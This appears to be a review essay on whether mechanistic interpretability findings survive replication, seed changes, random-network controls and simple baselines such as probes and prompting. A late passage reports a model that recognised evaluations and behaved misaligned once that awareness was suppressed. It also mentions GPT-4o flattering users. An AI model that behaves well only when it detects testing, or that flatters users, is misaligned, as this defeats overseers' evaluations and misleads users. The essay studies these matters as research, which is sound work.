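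Differences in circuit size also largely explain the paper's most striking figure, a median overlap of 4%. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of it. By Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in nearly half of all pairs, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%.

### Can different circuits do the same thing?

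A model may have several routes to the same answer. If either of two connections is enough to produce it, a program like ACDC can remove either one, and a slight change in the prompts may determine which. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different parts carry out the same computation.

The experiment used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and has to predict "D". Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The experiment covered five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, produced 75 circuits.

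Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that models copy rare and common words in different ways.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections did. Connections found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also replaced a model's internal state at the last word of a prompt with its state from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

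Such a result means little if the tests can't detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew one existed. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start. In six models, they confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components by disabling each group in turn. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

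The result for the largest Pythia model fits less well, because circuits found with common words got 72% right on rare words, while those found with rare words got 92% right on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits. ACDC also kept or removed each connection for all positions in the text at once, so it could have missed two bands using the same connection at different positions.

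Mahale replied by checking whether his circuits got the same prompts right. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by luck. Two circuits that are each right on an unrelated 70% of prompts will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by luck. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for luck alone. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, and he concluded that they were not interchangeable.

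That conclusion seems right for his circuits, but it doesn't refute Makou and colleagues. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts, so they were poor explanations. His largest were right on about 95%, and at that accuracy kappa mainly measures whether two circuits make the same few mistakes. Makou and colleagues used one program with one threshold per model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Careful repeated runs of one method can find interchangeable circuits, even if the full range of published settings also produces many circuits that don't work.

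### Harmless differences and false findings

A difference between two circuits is harmless if both reproduce the model's behaviour, each works on the prompts used to find the other, and researchers would draw the same conclusion from either. A conclusion that depends on which circuit the program happened to return is probably false or at least unsupported.

The same 75 circuits support some conclusions and not others. They don't support the claim that the model has separate machinery for rare words, because the supposedly separate parts help with all words. They also don't establish which connections the model uses to copy, since another run gives a different list that works equally well. They do support the claim that the model finds the earlier occurrence of a word and repeats the word that followed it. In the larger models, the attention heads that do this were concentrated among the connections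 common to all conditions.

Whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour also depends on how strictly researchers test it. According to Makou and colleagues, most studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including connections the program had rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised an incomplete circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points. They also found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. This may help explain why so many of the Llama circuits failed.

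### Features that appear in only one run

The same question is simpler for sparse autoencoders. Researchers can keep the language model and the data fixed, retrain the autoencoder from different initial weights, and count how many features reappear.

Each feature has two directions in the space of the model's internal activity, one that detects the feature and one that writes it back. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two runs one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if both of its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

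Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia from different seeds, shared 42% of their features. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to it. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that another would find, which is a problem for anyone trying to list everything a model represents. Someone who finds no feature related to deception might have found one with a different seed.

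Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had overlooked this when it used the collection to show that features match well between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depends on the shared seed.

### Can researchers make features more consistent?

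In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that low consistency is avoidable. They trained several types of autoencoder on the same Pythia model and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at once, scored highest, at 0.80. This score is the average cosine similarity between matched features, so it isn't comparable with the 42%, which is the share of features above a cutoff. Their autoencoders were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller ones are more consistent.

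The most frequent group of features was the most consistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest group. This matters for safety if the features people most want to find, such as those for rare dangerous behaviour, are also the least likely to reappear in another run.

The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues found that TopK did best and the older standard type did poorly, partly because many of its features were rarely active. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite in GPT-2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also found that the older type was more stable in GPT-2, though it reconstructed the model's activity less accurately. The results may differ because the studies used different models, or because Song, Muhamed and colleagues tuned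 each type for consistency.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. On average, a feature came back in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features came back in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. More training helped at first, but even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8% of features were still unstable.

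Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, yet removing the unstable ones damaged the model's predictions much less. Unstable features more often responded to spelling, such as a particular string of letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. Any two different directions on a flat sheet can describe every point on it, so two autoencoders may describe the same sheet with different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay on such a sheet. Those 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. As with the interchangeable circuits, the region may be a real finding even when the individual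 features are not. The researchers caution that this geometry may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

One remedy for seed dependence is to train several autoencoders and combine their results. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It had far fewer unstable features than the originals and reconstructed the model's activity almost as well. Like most such remedies, this one requires several training runs.

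*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would reappear in other runs, a check that takes less compute than retraining. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. It also found that stability depends heavily on how many features may be active at once. With 64 active features, about 64% were stable, but with 256 almost none were. A researcher who raises this limit to get a better reconstruction could therefore lose nearly all the repeatable features.

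### Separately trained models

Each of these experiments re-examined a language model without retraining it. A claim about how language models work in general must also hold after retraining.

It isn't obvious what counts as finding the same mechanism twice. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so "the third head in layer five" has no fixed counterpart in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott suggests five things that could match: what a component does, when it develops during training, how deep in the model it sits, how it interacts with other components, and where it lies in the space of possible weights. A finding may carry over in only some of these respects.

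Trott tested two of them on attention heads that attend to the preceding word, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to that word. The position of these heads varied much more, especially between models of different sizes.

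This is encouraging, but attending to the previous word is about the simplest thing an attention head can do, and useful to almost any language model. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output. Makou and colleagues' small models with two rules are a harder test. Of ten models that differed only in their seeds, seven learned both rules almost perfectly, but in one of the seven the rules did not rely on cleanly separate groups of components. So even models that perform equally well on a simple task may be organised differently inside.

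Trott could do this study because Pythia's developers had released the extra seeds. Developers usually release only one trained version of a model, since a second costs as much to train as the first. Nobody outside the company can therefore check whether a claim about a large commercial model holds in a version trained with another seed. A company that only wants to know whether its own model is safe to release doesn't need its findings to hold in other models. But researchers who develop a method on GPT-2 small and hope to use it on a much larger model do need this, and they have mostly tested it in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

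## Do interpretability methods beat simple baselines?

An edge detector is a program that traces the outlines in an image. For a given image, its output is the same whatever the random seed, but that output can't explain an image classifier because the detector never uses one.

Researchers therefore need tests besides stability. They can compare an interpretability method with a simpler tool for the same job, as a drug trial compares a new drug with an old one. They can also apply the method to a control with nothing to find, like a placebo in a trial. If the method still reports findings, it may be producing them itself. A method that passes the control test may still perform worse than a simpler tool.

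### Saliency maps of a random network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a network with random weights as a control. The paper replaced a trained ImageNet classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but Guided Backprop, a popular method that discards negative values as it works back from the answer to the pixels, gave almost the same maps throughout, and these looked much like the output of an edge detector.

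A second test used networks trained on images of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depended on the choice of images. A picture of a single digit has only one interesting part, so a random network's map may highlight the same place as a trained network's. They added shapes to some of the digit images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to read the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's.

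Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method can pass the randomisation test by producing noise, because the test measures how similar two maps are, and two maps of unrelated random pixels are about as dissimilar as possible. They also found that randomising only the upper layers leaves many strong signals from the lower layers in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided Backprop beat plain gradients on another test, which blurs the parts of an image that a map marks as important and checks how much the classifier's output changes.

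These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, because Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the entire network and Guided Backprop's maps still barely changed. Such a map can't show whether the network has learned anything. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, as Adebayo and colleagues had, that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights.

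### How to train a sparse autoencoder

Most of the recent tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a model's internal activity $x$ by $\sum_i a_i d_i$. The encoder computes the feature strengths $a_i$, and the decoder contains the directions $d_i$. In the traditional version, training adjusts both parts to reduce

$$L = \Big\| x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

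averaged over a large sample of text. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose one set of strengths adds up to 3 and leaves an error of 0.5, while another adds up to 8 and leaves an error of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.8 and 0.9, so training favours the first set. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the losses are 0.53 and 0.18, so training favours the second set, which is more accurate but less sparse. Several newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

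The formula doesn't reward features for having a meaning. Researchers hope that the most economical description of a model's activity will consist of the concepts the model uses. After training, they usually have a language model label the features. They can then detect a concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model by strengthening the feature while the model writes, though neither task requires an SAE.

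### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other tools for both jobs. It used the Gemma Scope SAEs on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the SAE feature labels and generated 144 examples per concept for the methods that learn from labelled data.

One of these methods, difference-in-means, takes only a few lines of code. If $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the model's average activity on passages with the concept and $\bar{h}^{-}$ its average on passages without it, the method uses the direction

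$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

It detects the concept by measuring how far new activity points along $w$, and steers the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activity. A linear probe also uses a single direction, but finds it by training a classifier.

The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

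| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (new in AxBench) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Telling the model in a prompt to mention a concept worked more than five times as well as strengthening the concept's SAE feature. Much of the SAEs' deficit in detecting concepts came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still hardly better than the score from counting the words in a passage.

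The same table contains a clear success for interpretability. Difference-in-means and word counting learned from the same labelled examples, but only difference-in-means used the model's internal activity. It put 5.8% of pairs in the wrong order, about a third fewer than word counting's 8.6%. It also beat prompting, though this comparison is less even, because the prompted model was given no labelled examples and rated passages on a coarse scale from 0 to 2.

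In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They used the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to find features that matched topics such as baseball, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored far higher than SAE steering had in AxBench. On several of the sites, it did about as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting.

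Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench and did not run it on the new topics. Prompting scored higher on these topics than it had in AxBench, possibly because the topics were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Metric learning researchers made the same kind of comparison when they copied old baseline scores into new tables. The result is good evidence that poor labels held SAEs back, but weaker evidence that SAEs can match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging the model, which makes it more useful for checking a feature's label than for use in a product.

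### Probes on 113 datasets

AxBench gave every concept the same, fairly large number of training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The SAE probe selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers that used the model's activity directly, with ten hyperparameter settings each.

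To avoid test-set feedback, they imitated a practitioner choosing from a toolkit:

1. For each task, pick the baseline with the best validation score and record its test score.
2. Add the SAE probes to the toolkit and pick again in the same way.
3. Compare the average test scores with and without SAEs.

With plenty of data, the second toolkit selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs also brought no meaningful gain with very few training examples or very unequal classes. They did not outperform logistic regression when the experimenters flipped some training labels.

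SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the scale used in AxBench's detection test. On a French translation of the text, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text, not just at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their baseline still used only the last word, and when they trained another that could use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising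 results repeatedly fooled them, then disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was small compared with the scatter and not statistically significant.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including under conditions that differed from the training data, and SAEs did worse than linear probes. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their work, reports that probes on the model's full internal activity were nearly perfect in a test on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs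 a lower priority because of this and parallel work. Linear probes also read a model's internal activity, so the result counts against SAEs but not against interpretability in general.

### Concepts nobody has thought of

All these tasks start with a concept that someone has already named. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of patients' health. A probe can't do this directly because training it requires labelled examples of the concept.

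Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets offer some support. In one, the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A feature that did this fairly well responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT passages ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything else about ChatGPT's style.

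The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority considerably more often than logistic regression did. Its accuracy on the full test set was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the other sentences. A classifier that uses a single feature is probably less able to fit the errors in its training labels.

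Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could also have revealed both problems. By then, though, they knew what to look for in the ChatGPT data, which makes it easier to find with any tool. A fairer test would give the same flawed datasets to several teams, some with SAEs and some without, and count the problems each team found. The argument that SAEs help researchers discover problems is plausible, but so far it is mostly untested against a baseline. A single SAE can also miss features that another would find, as the earlier experiments with different seeds showed.

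### Autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge SAEs by whether their features are easy to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Adebayo and colleagues' control to this measure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals, then trained SAEs on the activity of both the trained and the random models.

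A language model wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to judge which words in a text activated the feature. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. High scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

But as Heap and colleagues recognise, a random network is an imperfect control. A given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random layers change these numbers but don't necessarily erase the differences between words, so an SAE may correctly find a feature for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days. When they removed this structure by using fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell close to chance.

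The features also differed in ways the scores didn't capture. In random models, they typically responded to one or a few words, even in later layers, whereas later-layer features in trained models responded to a wider range of words. One would expect this if the trained models were building more abstract concepts.

### Autoencoders with random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They first built artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 true features, and the SAEs had exactly 3,200 features with which to recover them.

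When all the true features were equally common, one type of SAE, BatchTopK, accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. TopK, a closely related type, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. Missing the rare features is a problem for the discovery argument, since an unknown concept is quite likely to be rare.

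On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was partly restricted. One kept the feature directions $d_i$ at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder at its random starting values. The third, a "soft-frozen" version, let each direction move only as far as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched the ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 to their 0.90 on how well labels predicted a feature's activity, and 0.69 to their 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French, it scored 0.73 to their 0.72.

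But the soft-frozen version is far from random, because it can still learn a lot. Its encoder trains freely, and a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction that would reduce the loss.

The fully frozen versions are better placebos, and they did worse on most tests. With random directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a labelling score above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where the version with random directions matched the ordinary SAE's score of 0.70 at one setting. Among 73,728 features, one will probably match a given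 concept reasonably well by chance.

Detecting concepts with the best single feature is therefore a poor test of whether an SAE has learned the right directions. Editing facts does distinguish ordinary SAEs from ones with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that directions stay near their random starting values during ordinary training, which may help explain why different seeds give different features. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to abandon SAEs.

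### How long did the correction take?

The main tests came after researchers had adopted the methods. Guided Backprop dates from 2014, and Adebayo and colleagues tested it in 2018. The delay was shorter for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023, and AxBench and the study by Heap and colleagues followed 16 months later, in January 2025. In between, OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task.

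Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early control in 2023, in one of the first papers on SAEs for language models. They compared trained and random single-layer transformers and found that labels fitted the trained model's features clearly better. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The early control was sound for a tiny model, but nobody seems to have repeated it on large ones until the method was already popular.

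Many of the critics had built SAEs themselves. Seven of the eight people behind the Google DeepMind results had worked on Gemma Scope, and two of them also co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. Korznikov and colleagues had published their own SAE design in 2025. In recommender systems, by contrast, most developers of the neural methods had not answered their critics' questions. Wu and colleagues presented a new method, ReFT-r1, alongside their negative results on SAEs, which probably made the comparison more rewarding to publish. They still reported that prompting beat ReFT-r1 at steering.

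Researchers who apply interpretability in other sciences may take longer to adopt such tests. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to review 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025. It found that 86% used a single interpretability method and nearly half checked the results by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against in 2018. The review doesn't separate earlier papers from later ones, so it can't show whether practice has improved.

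Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on models that predict where proteins attach to DNA, using known attachment sites as the right answers. For CTCF, a protein with a long, distinctive site, the methods usually marked roughly the right place. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, they almost always missed it. A researcher could have made any of the five methods look reliable by publishing only a few good examples, as most of the papers did.

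## How closely does interpretability resemble the rest of machine learning?

Critics compared SAEs with simple baselines within 16 months of the method's first major paper. Metric learning researchers, by contrast, spent about four years copying a bad score for the contrastive loss from one paper to the next. Interpretability researchers may have better habits, or SAEs may have attracted critics because they were so popular. This table compares interpretability with the rest of machine learning on features that produced errors or helped to correct them:

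| Feature | Rest of machine learning | Interpretability | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and venues | Universities and AI companies; large conferences | Much the same, plus small safety organisations and online forums | Close |
| Incentives | Beat the best published score | Offer a new and convincing explanation | Partial |
| Cost of a repeat run | Often a new training run | Low for a released model, very high if the model needs retraining | Partial |
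| Baselines | Often untuned or missing | Often missing until critics add them | Close |
| Shared score | Common | A few recent ones, none dominant | Poor |
| Publication outside peer review | Preprints, usually followed by a conference | Also company websites and forum posts that may never go to a conference | Partial |
| Would users notice a false result? | Often, once they rely on the method | Often not | Poor |

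### Similar people, similar temptations

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out the field's unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of these researchers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, which also produce other machine learning research, and many others worked at small organisations such as Apollo Research.

Interpretability researchers have slightly different incentives from researchers who compete on benchmarks, because they need to convince readers of an explanation rather than report a higher score. Leavitt and Morcos worried that pictures make it too easy to convince readers. One way to study a neuron in an image model is to generate the image that excites it most. If the neuron responds to static, the method may produce a plain grey square. Anyone who saw only the square would describe the neuron wrongly, and nothing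 in the picture would reveal the mistake.

Researchers can also claim more than their experiments support. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. This shows that the information is there, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had language models rate 186 claims from interpretability papers on a scale with correlation at the bottom and interventions above it. Depending on the rater, 34 to 51% of the claims were rated as stronger than the method allowed. The true share is uncertain because the raters agreed only moderately (0.52 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and human specialists might judge differently.

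Interpretability most closely resembles the rest of machine learning in its missing baselines. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes from the inside how they went unnoticed. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. That measure can rank SAEs against each other, but it can't show whether the best one is more useful than a linear probe. The common set-up for diffusion recommenders had the same gap.

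### Cheap checks on open models

Repeating an Atari study can take years of computing, but checking an interpretability paper can take an afternoon because the model is already trained. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check interpretability projects. The checks, which included re-running the code and trying the finding on new cases, took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

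This advantage disappears when a claim has to hold after retraining, since developers rarely release more than one trained version of a model. Outsiders can't examine the internal activity of the largest commercial models at all. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) complained that outsiders therefore can't tell whether some new results on open models apply to models with unpublished designs.

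### No single score, and few ways to notice an error

If two teams disagree about which image classifier is better, they can run both on the same photographs. Interpretability results can be harder to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Their methods were too different for anyone to compare the results directly, and the dispute lasted until a third paper in 2025 showed that both were partly right.

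Much of the discussion of interpretability takes place outside peer review. Barez and colleagues use colours in their survey to mark which of the main works they cite had not been formally published. Anthropic posts short reports online and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One of these, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. It adopted an idea from a separate forum post and came with code, so ideas clearly spread quickly this way. Criticism spreads less well because it is scattered over forums, chat servers and social media, where Lan and colleagues say people can easily miss or lose it. But conference reviewers in other fields accepted papers with weak baselines for years, so interpretability may not lose much by skipping peer review.

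A bigger worry is that users are less able to notice when an interpretability method fails. A company that adopts a bad optimiser will see its training go badly, but someone who receives a false explanation of a model usually has nothing to check it against. Leavitt and Morcos describe two experiments that tested whether saliency maps helped people predict a network's answers. The maps didn't help in one experiment and helped only weakly in the other. By then, researchers had already applied such maps to medical images.

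Google DeepMind's post describes a more recent case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The result is useful if the change removed only the awareness. If it also damaged the model in some other way, that damage could have caused some of the increase, and we can't tell from the rate alone whether it did. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

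### Will corrections come faster or slower?

Leavitt and Morcos come closest to saying that interpretability will go through the same slow repair as the rest of machine learning. In 2020 they called for falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative evidence instead of hand-picked images, and tests with human users, and noted that others had made similar pleas for machine learning as a whole. They also described critics of saliency methods who used the flaws they found to design better ones. Later critics found those new methods badly limited too. Leavitt and Morcos took this as a sign of healthy science, but it also means that one round of criticism was not enough.

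Critics of interpretability keep making the same requests. Lan and colleagues cite Stephen Casper's 2023 call for engineering standards and his complaint that researchers show results only on favourable tasks. In May 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* judged four families of methods by whether their claims can be refuted, reproduced and used for prediction. None met all three conditions. Linear probes passed on reproducibility and SAEs failed. These results are judgments rather than measurements, but they are worse than defenders of the field's progress since 2020 would have expected.

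One could also argue that interpretability is worse placed than the rest of machine learning. A bad idea in image classification usually lowers accuracy, so researchers can build better classifiers despite loose statistics. Interpretability has no comparable measure of how well people understand a network, so researchers who are equally loose with statistics may spend years refuting results instead of building on them.

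Google DeepMind's experience supports this. The team writes that in the first six months it learned little about the main promise of SAEs, even as its scores improved. It says it learned much more once it tried them on practical tasks.

But public scores are less effective than this argument implies. Search and recommendation researchers had shared scores for years and still published gains that didn't accumulate, because a score eliminates a bad idea only if somebody enters a strong alternative. A good score for interpretability may also be possible. The main obstacle is that researchers need models whose inner workings they already know. They can't be sure what a model learned if they train it in the ordinary way, and a model forced to learn a particular procedure may not resemble the models people care about. These problems make a benchmark less trustworthy than ImageNet, though still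 better than judging explanations by eye.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, and goes too far in concluding that none of the field's exciting findings has lasted. Heads that attend to the previous word appeared in nearly every Pythia model Trott examined, and plain gradient maps passed the randomisation test that Guided Backprop failed.

Nobody seems to have made the full case that interpretability is better placed, but each of its two parts has a defender. Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and notes that biologists have not given up. The second part is that interpretability researchers report their own failures, as Google DeepMind's team did with SAEs.

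Potts is more cautious about safety, where he writes that he still has no success story to point to. His example is GPT-4o, which at one point flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it without analysing its internal mechanisms.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's re-examination of his own earlier work, shows that self-correction can be good but slow. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They read it as evidence of superposition, the idea that networks save space by storing unrelated concepts in the same neurons. This idea became a main reason for training SAEs. Cammarata now says they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons. It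 was the only such example they had shown, and he knows of no other.

Few researchers would be so open about a mistake in a famous result. But the correction took about seven years and came from one of the two people who had made it. InceptionV1 was public and small, so hundreds of others could easily have checked the result, but apparently none of them had enough reason to.

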